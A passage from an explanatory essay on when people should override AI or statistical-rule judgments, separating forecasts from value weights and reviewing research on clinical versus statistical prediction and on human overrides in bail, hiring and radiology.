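# When people should override an AI system's value judgments

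## What is in dispute when a person overrides an AI's value judgment?

A value judgment is a judgment about what is good, right or more important, not a forecast of what will happen. Doctors make value judgments when they decide which patient should get a scarce organ, and charities make them when they choose whose treatment to pay for. AI systems now produce them too. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) observe that interactions with AI increasingly call for value judgments as well as facts. They studied how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, handle simplified dilemmas about who should receive a kidney.

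In many such settings a person has the last word, and sometimes that person feels that the recommendation is wrong. This feeling is an intuition, a judgment that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. Acting on it leads to an override, or veto, which is a decision not to follow the recommendation of a rule or an AI system. Since the 1950s psychologists have compared experts with statistical rules, which are fixed procedures for combining data, derived from past cases with known outcomes. They have also studied what happens when the experts may overrule the rule. Nearly all of that work concerns forecasts. A recommendation about what to do contains more than a forecast, so it matters which part the person rejects.

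### Forecast, weights and verdict

Any recommendation has three parts. The forecast is an estimate of what each option will lead to. The weights are how much importance the recommender attaches to those results. The verdict is the option chosen by applying the weights to the forecast.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, use economists' standard model of a decision-maker who chooses an action x without knowing the state of the world, θ. Each pair of action and state has a payoff, u(x, θ). The best action is the one with the highest average payoff, weighting each possible state by its probability. Prediction supplies the probabilities, but somebody has to work out u separately.

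Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a credit card payment. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the chance of fraud is 10 percent and that approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank $200. If turning away an honest customer costs $10 in lost goodwill, approving loses $20 on average and refusing loses $9, so the bank should refuse. If turning away an honest customer costs $50 instead, refusing loses $45 on average, so the bank should approve, even though the chance of fraud is the same.

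In 2019 Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people could judge what outcomes are worth, because AI then had no way to work out the payoffs people attach to them. Now a model asked how to divide a budget will produce the forecast, the weights and the verdict together, often in one paragraph and without separating them.

Kentucky's bail courts offer an unusually clear example of the difference between a prediction and a recommendation. From March 2011, the state scored arrested people with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The score ran from 0 to 24 and predicted whether a defendant, once released, would miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges could hear whether the defendant's risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above). In June 2011, a new law kept the scoring the same but added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring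 money bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to separate the recommendation from the prediction, and describes a recommendation as a "normative mapping from predictions to actions".

The value judgment was the cut-off at 14 points. About 90 percent of cases fell below it, although judges had released only 32 percent of defendants without money bail before the law. A legislature that wanted to match judges' existing practice would have put the cut-off at 4, and one that wanted more defendants to post money could have put it at 2. Any of these cut-offs could be used with the same risk scores, because ranking defendants by risk does not determine how much risk a state should accept to keep people out of jail. Albright estimates that the recommendation by itself raised the share of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off.

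Some organisations deliberately keep forecasts separate from value judgments. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donors' money, explains its method in *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*. By its rough estimate, $10,000 could double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year or prevent two children from dying of malaria. To compare these forecast outcomes, GiveWell uses what it calls moral weights: 1 for doubling one person's consumption for a year and, on average, 100 for averting a death. Malaria prevention therefore scores 200, and doubling consumption scores 15. Malaria prevention would still score higher with any weight above 7.5 for averting a death, so a donor could disagree widely with GiveWell about the weights and reach the same verdict.

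The forecast and the weights also differ in how they can be checked. A criterion is the standard for scoring a judgment right or wrong, such as whether a released defendant came to court. Forecasts usually have one, though it may be hard to observe. As McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*, nobody can see whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come to court. It is unclear whether weights have a criterion at all. In a survey funded by GiveWell, about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya valued averting deaths more highly, relative to extra income, than GiveWell's staff had. The results were evidence of what people prefer, and GiveWell took them into account, but it accepts that further work will not resolve "what are ultimately ethical judgments".

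The parts cannot always be separated cleanly. Kentucky's score counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as "misconduct", and whoever decided to group them had already made a judgment about what matters. Still, the division is good enough to locate most disagreements.

### The fund and the five children

One example will serve throughout. All its figures are invented.

A charitable fund has $10 million and two proposals. The first would buy a drug for five children with a rare disease, whose names the board knows. All five will die without the drug, and four should survive with it. The second would pay for malaria prevention at a cost of $5,000 per life saved, which comes to 2,000 lives. The drug would take all the money, so the fund can't do both. An AI system reads the proposals and recommends malaria prevention. Letting the five children die seems plainly wrong to the board members,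 and they want to overrule the AI.

The price of a life is realistic. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes a grant that GiveWell expects to avert about 67,000 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, or one for roughly every $4,100.

The forecast is four lives against 2,000, and every life has equal weight, so the verdict follows at once. Only a very large change to the forecast or the weights would reverse it. If the board thinks the malaria estimate is too optimistic, preventing a death would have to cost more than $2.5 million, 500 times the stated figure, before the drug saved more lives. If the board accepts the forecast but thinks the five children should count for more, it would have to count each of them as more than 500 of the others. Counting each named child as ten gives only 40 against 2,000. So neither ordinary doubts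 about the numbers nor a mild preference for the children it knows can explain what the board feels.

### Where the objection could come from

*A fact that the AI lacks.* Suppose that a year ago the fund's director promised the five families the drug, in a letter that was not among the papers the AI read. The board has private information, meaning relevant facts that a person has and the AI lacks, and its unease may be a response to the promise even if nobody has mentioned it yet. Researchers on statistical rules call the extreme version a broken-leg case, in which a person knows a rare, decisive fact that the rule omits.

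The promise does not affect the forecasts of four lives and 2,000 lives, which are still correct. But turning down the drug now also means breaking the fund's promise to families who relied on it, and the AI didn't know that when it compared the options. The board can easily test what is in dispute by showing the AI the letter and asking again. If the AI now recommends the drug, the dispute was about a fact and is over. If it still recommends prevention, the dispute is about values, specifically how much weight a promise should have against 2,000 lives.

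*A different weight.* Even if there was no promise and the board knows nothing that the AI does not, its members may believe that people owe more to identified individuals who need help now than to strangers whom nobody can yet identify. Plenty of ordinary conduct fits this belief. Rescuers will spend almost anything to reach a trapped miner, far more than mining companies spend to prevent each expected death. The reply is that the 2,000 are just as real as the five. Each of them has a name or will have one, and the only difference is that the board does not know it.

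A board that rejects this reply has to address the factor of 500. It could accept the number, though few people would seriously do so. More plausibly, it could deny that its duty to the five children works like a multiplier. A doctor does not abandon a patient halfway through an operation because the same hours would save more people elsewhere, and her reason is not that she assigns the patient a very large weight. Whether the fund has the same kind of duty to the five children is a moral question that more data on malaria will not settle.

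The board's feeling may come from an irrelevant influence. Suppose the drug proposal came with a photograph of the five children and the malaria proposal came with a spreadsheet. If the photograph had shown a child with malaria instead, the board might have favored the malaria proposal, even though both options would have been the same. A feeling caused by the photograph is therefore no evidence about which option is better.

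A photograph is less certain to sway a board than charity advertising suggests. In the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), a picture of a child changed what participants felt but did not raise the amount they were willing to donate, and in one experiment a personal letter from a child's parents lowered it. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) likewise found no difference between appeals that showed one victim and appeals that showed many. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* (2016) suggests that a picture affects giving only if it helps the donor form a coherent mental image and feel sympathy. The photograph in the example stands for any influence of this sort.

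Fear of blame is probably the more serious one in a boardroom. Newspapers can print the five children's names if the fund turns them down, but no one will ever be able to say which 2,000 people died because it turned down malaria prevention. Albright thinks something like this was at work in Kentucky, where a judge who released the wrong person had a visible mistake to answer for. After June 2011, a judge could point to the legislature's recommendation, and lenient decisions became more common. Blame is irrelevant to which option is better unless a scandal would drive away the fund's donors and so reduce its ability to save lives next year. In that case, the scandal belongs in the forecast like any other consequence.

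Only a missing fact or a different weight could justify a veto. Neither does so automatically, since the promise may not be worth 2,000 lives and the board may be mistaken about what it owes to whom. A board that vetoes because of an irrelevant influence, such as the photograph, might happen to do the right thing, but its feeling about the photograph would give it no reason to think so.

The board can't tell by introspection which of these it has, because an intuition doesn't come with its reasons. Recoiling because of a half-remembered promise may feel exactly like recoiling because of a photograph. People are also good at finding respectable reasons afterwards, so a member whom the picture moved may sincerely talk about duties to identified people.

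Research on forecasts faces a simpler version of this problem. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) ask whether people who override a predictive algorithm add valuable private information (the missing fact) or bring back human biases and mistakes (the irrelevant influence). They can count how often each judge's overrides improved on the algorithm because there is a criterion for judging bail decisions. Their comparison holds the goal fixed, so it cannot include a person who gives a consideration a different weight. That possibility makes overrides of value judgments much harder to assess.

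### Being right and having the right to decide

Someone might defend the board without claiming that it is correct, by arguing that donors entrusted the fund's money to the board and that the decision is the board's to make. This is a reason of authority, as distinct from an epistemic reason, which is a reason to think that the person is more likely than the AI to be right.

The authority to make a decision doesn't depend on being right about it. A competent adult may refuse an operation even when the surgeon is almost certainly right that it would help. A clerk in the fund's office might see correctly that the board is about to make a terrible mistake, but she would still have no authority to redirect the $10 million herself. In Kentucky, a judge could set the recommendation aside by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The law gave judges that power, but this isn't evidence of how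 often they used it well.

Public argument about AI often conflates the two, but there are exceptions. For example, Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei put legitimacy and self-determination above efficiency in the dispute that followed.

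Most of what follows concerns the epistemic question. Settling who has the authority to veto doesn't help the board members decide whether they should. With 2,000 lives on one side, they presumably also want to know whether their reaction has any value as evidence.

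## How often do statistical rules beat expert judgment, and why?

For almost a century, researchers have checked professionals' forecasts and those of simple formulas against what later happened.

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each prisoner, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offenses, favored success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided.

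In 1943 Theodore Sarbin ran a similar test on college counselors who forecast first-year grades. His formula used only a student's high school record and one aptitude score. The counselors also had a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's life, further test scores and an interview. They were as accurate as the formula for women and less accurate for men.

Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered about 20 such comparisons in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). By Grove and Meehl's later count, the statistical rule did at least as well as the experts in every one. Expert judgment, which Meehl called clinical prediction, differs from a statistical rule in that the expert combines the data in his or her head. The data can be of any kind, including an expert's own impressions.

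*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) restates Meehl's conditions for a fair comparison. The expert and the rule should work from exactly the same data, since otherwise one may win because it had more information. The rule should also be tested on cases that weren't used to build it. A formula with enough variables can fit fifty past patients almost perfectly by picking up coincidences that won't help predict the fifty-first.

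Researchers have often broken the condition that the experts and the rule use the same data, usually by giving the experts additional information. Dawes and colleagues point out that such a study is still informative if the rule wins, because the experts lost despite their advantage. If the experts win, we can't tell whether they reasoned better or had better information.

### Psychosis, brain damage and cancer

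*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 article in *Science* by the same three authors, describes several of these comparisons. The best known concerns the MMPI, a long questionnaire that produces a profile of scores on separate scales. Psychologists used it to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones, and many believed that the difference lay in the overall pattern of scores, which simply adding the scores would miss. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) describes the data, which consisted of 861 profiles from seven hospitals and clinics. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists of varying experience had rated the profiles from least to most psychotic.

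Goldberg's own rule added three of the scores, subtracted two others and compared the total with a cut-off. It classified 70 percent of the patients correctly. The judges averaged 62 percent, and the best reached 67 percent. Some judges then practiced on other profiles with the correct diagnosis printed on the back, but after 4,000 practice judgments none had matched the rule. One weakness of the study is that the recorded diagnoses it treated as correct were themselves human judgments, although the clinicians who made them presumably had more information than a questionnaire provides.

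Leli and Filskov (1984) asked clinicians to detect progressive brain dysfunction from the results of intelligence tests. A rule built on one group of patients classified 83 percent of a new group correctly. Without seeing the rule's answers, experienced clinicians classified 58 percent correctly from the same results, and inexperienced clinicians 63 percent.

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study shows more clearly where experts go wrong. The pathologists he studied saw useful information in biopsy slides but lost it when they combined their observations in their heads. Einhorn followed 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that doctors could not yet treat. Three pathologists rated nine features of each patient's slides that they considered relevant, and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. Einhorn then used the first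 100 cases to build formulas from the nine separate ratings, and these formulas did predict survival in the other 93 cases, though only modestly.

### The record as a whole

William Grove and colleagues later searched for every comparison published in English since the 1920s that dealt with health or human behavior. Their meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, appeared in full in 2000 and covered 136 studies on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They counted a clear win only when the gap was at least about as large as the one between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that standard, the rule won in 47 percent of the studies and the experts in 6 percent. The two were about equal in the rest.

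The experts had at least as much data as the rule in every study, and more in most. Grove and Meehl hoped to find a field in which experts excelled, but the eight studies that favored the experts had no obvious feature in common. The experts' experience and years of training made little difference.

The average advantage of statistical rules is modest. It was about 10 percent in Grove's collection, according to an overview from Palo Alto University. The same overview reports that a 2006 meta-analysis of 67 studies, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, found an advantage of 13 percent overall and 17 percent for predicting violent or criminal behavior. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2024) pooled 31 studies containing 45,673 judgments about who would offend, and again found that risk assessment tools predicted better than unstructured judgment.

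Grove and Meehl count a tie as a win for the rule because a rule usually costs less. That is a good reason for a hospital to prefer the rule, but it has nothing to do with accuracy. In nearly half of the 136 studies, the experts were about as accurate as the rule.

A rule can beat an expert even if it predicts poorly. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania, where interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects and risk of future crime. About a quarter of those released failed within a year, for example by committing a crime or breaking the terms of parole. The interviewers' ratings were almost useless for predicting outcomes. None had a correlation above 0.06 with any outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. A formula using three facts about the prisoner's record reached 0.22, which still accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation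 in outcomes.

### Why adding up works

Consistency is part of the explanation. A rule always gives the same answer for the same data, which people often fail to do. Goldberg mentions that boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction may lead a clinician to rate the same case differently on different days. These fluctuations are unrelated to the patient, so on average they can only make the ratings less accurate.

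People also have trouble giving each fact the importance it deserves. A formula fitted to past cases bases its weights on the outcomes of those cases. An interviewer has to guess the weights, and may give too much weight to how a prisoner behaves in the interview. Among Pennsylvania parolees convicted of new offenses, the interviewers' ratings of assaultive potential had a correlation of 0.27 with the seriousness of the new offense. A single fact, whether the parolee had ever used heroin, had a correlation of 0.45.

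Statistical rules do nearly as well with crude weights as with exact ones, so their advantage over experts doesn't depend on exact weights. Burgess gave all 21 of his facts equal weight. In 1941 a researcher named Wittman built a scale of 30 ratings to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. She based the weights on her reading of earlier studies rather than calculating them from her patients' data. Grove and Meehl's figures imply that the scale placed about 81 percent of 343 patients in the correct one of five outcome categories, while the hospital's psychiatrists placed about 45 percent correctly. In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed that equal weights could beat expert judgment on several quite different prediction problems.

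A small calculation shows why the exact weights matter so little. Suppose two test scores vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.5. One formula adds them together, and another counts the first score double. The two totals have a correlation of 0.98, so they rank people in almost the same order. With more scores that overlap in this way, the weights usually matter even less. The important part is choosing relevant facts and knowing whether each counts for or against. Equal weights also avoid distortion from coincidences in a small sample. Still, formulas with fitted weights did best in Grove's collection, so calculating weights from past cases can help when there are enough of them.

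Experts might learn better weights if they found out promptly when they were wrong. Goldberg gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention center, who only occasionally learns what became of a caller. The Pennsylvania board got no feedback on the 15 percent of prisoners it refused to release. Quick and reliable feedback helps people develop skilled intuition in some occupations. But lack of feedback cannot be the whole explanation, since Goldberg's judges had the right answer on the back of every practice profile and still did not become as accurate as a sum of five scores.

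### How a model of a judge can beat the judge

If inconsistency makes experts much less accurate, a formula that imitates an expert might do better than the expert. Goldberg tested this with the same 29 psychologists. For each of them, he calculated which weighted sum of the 11 scores in an MMPI profile came closest to reproducing that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the patients' true diagnoses to build the formulas. Even so, 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated.

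Goldberg's formulas also usually won on profiles he had not used to build them. When he built them from half of the profiles and tested them on the other half, they won 86 percent of the comparisons. They won 72 percent when he built them from only a tenth, or 86 profiles.

The reason is easier to see in an equation that psychologists use to divide a judge's accuracy into parts. Accuracy here means the correlation between the ratings and the true diagnoses. In slightly simplified notation:

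accuracy of the judge = G × E × J + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − J²)

- E is how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis.
- J is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's own ratings. If J were 1, the judge would behave exactly like a formula.
- G is how closely the judge's formula agrees with the best one.
- C concerns whatever is left over in the judge's ratings, which no weighted sum captures. It is above zero if those leftovers contain some real insight into the diagnosis.

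Replacing the judge with the formula makes J equal to 1, so the second half of the equation becomes zero and the accuracy is G × E.

For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, E was 0.46, J was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Switching to the formula adds about 0.07 to accuracy, because the formula applies the psychologist's own policy consistently. It also subtracts about 0.045, because the formula discards the useful hunches in the leftovers, which no weighted sum could express. The net gain is just under 0.03, which raises accuracy from 0.28 to 0.31.

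The same thing can happen even when the correct answer is not a weighted sum. Goldberg cites an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson (1961), who trained people to judge objects by a complicated pattern of size, shape and color. By the end, one participant's judgments correlated at 0.84 with the correct answers, while a simple weighted sum that imitated those judgments reached 0.89.

Averaging several people's judgments also removes inconsistency, and in Goldberg's data it worked better than modeling one person. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had an accuracy of 0.35. Replacing that average with a formula lowered the accuracy slightly, to 0.33, because there was little inconsistency left to remove. A board may get some of the same benefit if its members write down their views before discussing them.

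Dawes saw in practice how little judgment added to a formula when he served on a graduate admissions committee at the University of Oregon. He found that a statistical screen could have removed 55 percent of the applicants whom the committee considered and rejected, without losing anyone it accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed the screen, but he secretly included some who had failed it and seemed to have a special strength that grades and test scores missed. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants got a rating high enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, another applicant above the cut-off had a comparable strength. However, the screen was judged against the committee's own opinions, so the episode shows that a formula could predict those opinions but leaves open whether the committee picked the best students.

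Models of judges have the same limitation, because they remove random errors but keep systematic ones. If photographs have always swayed a grants board, a model of its past grants will also favor proposals with photographs. Goldberg recommended the method for cases where no criterion is available, and building such a model does not require one. But he could show that his models beat his judges only because he had the patients' diagnoses to check them against.

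### Where doctors hold their own

Most of the exceptions that Dawes and colleagues knew of came from medicine. In one, a critical care specialist predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, and in another, doctors diagnosed better than a statistical formula. In both cases the doctors had seen the patients, so they may have noticed signs the formulas did not include. A later version of the scoring system, APACHE-III, outperformed doctors at predicting which intensive care patients would survive their hospital stay.

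By Meehl's conditions, those early wins don't show how well doctors combine data. But someone deciding whom to trust has a practical reason to listen to a doctor who has examined the patient and seen something the formula leaves out. The same may be true of a board member who has visited the district where the fund would pay for malaria prevention, but not of one who merely finds the estimate of 2,000 lives hard to believe.

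Medicine also has stronger theories than most of the fields in these studies. No theory of parole violation, for example, is nearly as reliable. Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted in 1989 that strong theories could give experts an advantage. A doctor who understands how a drug acts on the kidneys can work out that it will be dangerous for a patient with an unusual combination of conditions, even if no earlier patient had that combination. A rule derived from past cases would have no data on it.

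*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) provides the most substantial contrary evidence. The review covers 31 studies that tested rules and doctors on the same patients, for 13 conditions including blood clots, broken ankles and appendicitis. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, rules and doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses, and in 9 of these the rule also cleared more patients of having the disease. The rule missed more diagnoses in 8 comparisons and made up for this with fewer false alarms in only 2 of them. It missed fewer diagnoses in only 2 comparisons, and in both it raised more false alarms.

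These results differ greatly from Grove's 64 wins to 8. Sanders and colleagues think the differences between rules and doctors mostly reflect how cautious each was. One of their studies followed 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a blood clot in the lung. A checklist caught 96 percent of the clots, while doctors' estimates caught 71 percent. But the checklist cleared only 24 percent of the patients, while the doctors cleared 67 percent. It would be misleading to call either one more accurate, because choosing between them means deciding whether missing fewer clots is worth sending thousands more people for tests. That is a value judgment, like Kentucky's choice of a cut-off for releasing defendants.

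Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies in the review to be at high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects, and the errors could run in either direction. Researchers who worked out a rule's answer afterwards may already have known the diagnosis, which would favor the rule. In the ankle studies, doctors knew that most patients would get an X-ray anyway, so they may have been more willing than usual to say that one was unnecessary. In a randomized trial in France, doctors had ordered X-rays for 99.6 percent of patients when left to themselves and 79 percent with the rule, the reverse of what two of the three ankle studies found. Even so, the review is a good reason not to assume that a rule will beat a doctor who has examined the patient.

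### AI systems working alone

These studies are about simple rules, most of which combine a handful of numbers. Current AI systems are so different that the old results are better treated as history than as a guide to these systems. A language model can read the whole file, including letters and interview notes, so it can consider facts that nobody thought to put in a formula. But it may answer the same question differently when asked twice, so it does not automatically have the consistency that helped simple rules.

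*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest in which the forecasting platform Metaculus set ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two sides were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

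Four of the ten human professionals still scored higher than every bot. Adding more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in July 2026 that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on another test, ForecastBench.

The gap may already be wide in medicine. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that a Microsoft AI system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The study was a controlled simulation, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). A simulation makes it easier to give the system and the doctors the same data, as Meehl wanted, but it also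 prevents the doctors from examining a real patient. The physicians were also generalists, so the result does not show how the system would compare with a specialist in the relevant disease.

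## Do people improve on a rule by overriding it?

Suppose a formula predicts very accurately whether a certain professor will go to the movies this week, but he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so anyone who knows about the injury should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay home. Paul Meehl used an example like this in the 1950s to explain how an expert could beat a statistical rule, and psychologists have talked about broken-leg cases ever since.

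A programmer could add broken legs to the formula, but next week the professor might have a sick child or a burst pipe. There are endless facts like these, and most are too rare for past data to show how much they matter, though a person can often tell at once. The broken leg is also an unusually good reason to overrule a formula, because nobody doubts that it happened or how it will affect the professor's plans. A parole interviewer who finds a prisoner evasive has a much weaker reason to overrule one. The prisoner may only be nervous, and evasive prisoners may be no more likely than others to commit new crimes.

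Researchers can test whether experts recognize real exceptions to a rule by showing them the rule's answer along with the data and letting them override it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl described two early tests of this kind in their 1989 article. In one, Goldberg gave judges his formula's result for each patient's questionnaire. The judges improved a little, but every one would have done better by always following the formula. In the other, Leli and Filskov gave clinicians the answers from their rule for detecting brain dysfunction, which was right 83 percent of the time. Experienced clinicians' accuracy rose from 58 to 75 percent, and inexperienced clinicians' rose from 63 to 68 percent.

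When the clinicians departed from Leli and Filskov's rule, they created more mistakes than they corrected. For every 100 patients, the experienced clinicians made 8 more mistakes than the rule, and the inexperienced clinicians made 15 more.

Dawes and colleagues concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a rule find too many exceptions. But the clinicians in these studies saw only test results that the rule already used, so they had little chance of discovering anything like a broken leg. People who make such decisions at work usually have information that the rule doesn't use, so field studies are a fairer test of what overrides can achieve.

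### Hiring against the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for routine service jobs, similar to data entry or call-center work. An outside company supplied an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on which answers had predicted success among earlier workers. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred. Managers also had resumes and interviews, which gave them plenty of information beyond the ratings.

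The firms badly wanted workers who would stay. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, and new workers spent their first several weeks in paid training. The test helped somewhat in identifying who would stay longer. Among workers who left, those rated green stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. The managers who made the most exceptions hired workers who left sooner than those hired by other managers with similar applicants. Their workers should have stayed longest if managers made exceptions mainly because of what they had learned in interviews. The managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for higher output, either. Some of the firms recorded output per hour, and there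 was no sign that exceptions went with higher output.

The study was observational, and its data did not include job offers. So a manager would appear to have made exceptions if she hired yellow applicants after all the green ones turned her down. In a town with many better jobs, applicants might refuse offers and workers might quit early, even if the manager had made no mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues ran further analyses to limit this problem but could not remove it entirely.

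### Bail judges at the same release rate

The strongest evidence comes from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

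A judge might override the algorithm because she thinks it is wrong about which defendants are risky, or because she accepts its forecasts but is willing to take more risk to keep people out of jail. If the researchers had only compared her results with the algorithm's recommendations, they would have confused poor forecasting with leniency.

They solved this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 15 miss court or get arrested. We compare her 80 with the 80 defendants the algorithm scored as least risky. If 13 of those would have missed court or been arrested, the judge's choices about whom to release added two cases of misconduct. A more lenient judge might release 90 defendants but rank them exactly as the algorithm does. Her 90 would be the same people as the algorithm's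 90, so there would be no difference in misconduct and her leniency would not count against her.

The judge had detained some of the algorithm's 80 defendants, so nobody could see how they would have behaved if released. The researchers could estimate this because which judge heard a case depended largely on who was on shift, so different judges saw similar mixes of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show how often such defendants get into trouble. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers drew a line through the results of all the judges and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent.

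On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. About 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing defendants at random, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if the judges had released everyone. Taken literally, this means that the jailed defendants were less risky than the released ones, although the gap is only slightly larger than the standard error of the estimate.

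The judges were probably not pursuing some goal that these figures missed. Bail law in the city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crimes. The results also held within groups of defendants of the same race, age or education. A judge whose misconduct rate was predicted from her earlier cases to be one point above the algorithm's was, on average, about 0.7 points above it in her later ones, so luck does not explain the results well either.

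The 10 percent of judges who beat the algorithm amount to about six people, and the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them with confidence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, calls the evidence about them suggestive because the sample is small. The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much stronger. When the researchers substituted a more sophisticated algorithm that used the same information, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95 percent.

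### Radiologists and fact-checkers

A person can also waste good advice without rejecting it outright. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists an AI system's estimates of what chest X-rays showed. On average, the estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate, but background information that the AI did not have did.

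Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, says in an interview that the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the more than 225 radiologists (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*). Most of them would therefore have improved by copying its answers. They moved toward the AI's estimates, which helped when the AI was confident, especially when it was confident that a patient did not have the disease. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its estimate made the radiologists less accurate than they would have been without it.

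According to Moehring, the radiologists gave the AI less weight than its record deserved, and they overlooked that it was analyzing the same X-ray they were. Suppose a disease starts out with a 50 percent chance, and a faint shadow on the X-ray raises the chance to 60 percent. The radiologist and the AI both detect the shadow and estimate 60 percent. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she will arrive at 69 percent. The right answer is still 60 percent, because both estimates are based on the same shadow.

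In one experiment, human fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI even when it gave a statement a 95 percent chance of being true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. Moehring attributes this mostly to overconfidence, because the fact-checkers acted as though their own information was much better than it was.

People also accept recommendations that they should reject. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that human monitors in an experiment by Sele and Chugunova were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate. Monitors who behave this way would be poor safeguards, even if they rarely overrode good advice.

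Green had already argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that the vast majority of studies show people to be unreliable overseers. The studies that *Man and machine* reviews mostly fit this pattern. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions than people who did not, but worse ones than the algorithm. The same was true of Leli and Filskov's clinicians 35 years earlier. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all helped to predict whether judges would depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice.

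In a recent experiment in Peru, by contrast, managers did better than an algorithm. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) worked with the national agency that enforces environmental law, where managers normally decided which analyst would handle each case. The researchers randomly gave some analysts a list of cases chosen by an algorithm instead, and the share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. The managers had been giving complicated cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm didn't match them this way. We therefore shouldn't assume that every algorithm will do as well as Goldberg's formula. But the experiment compared the algorithm with managers who made all the assignments themselves, so it doesn't show whether managers would have improved the algorithm's list by editing it.

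### What the better judges did differently

The bail study provides the best evidence on what separates good overrides from bad ones. The researchers separated the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm (the weaker judges) from the rest (the stronger judges). On average, the weaker judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the stronger judges lowered it by 1.5.

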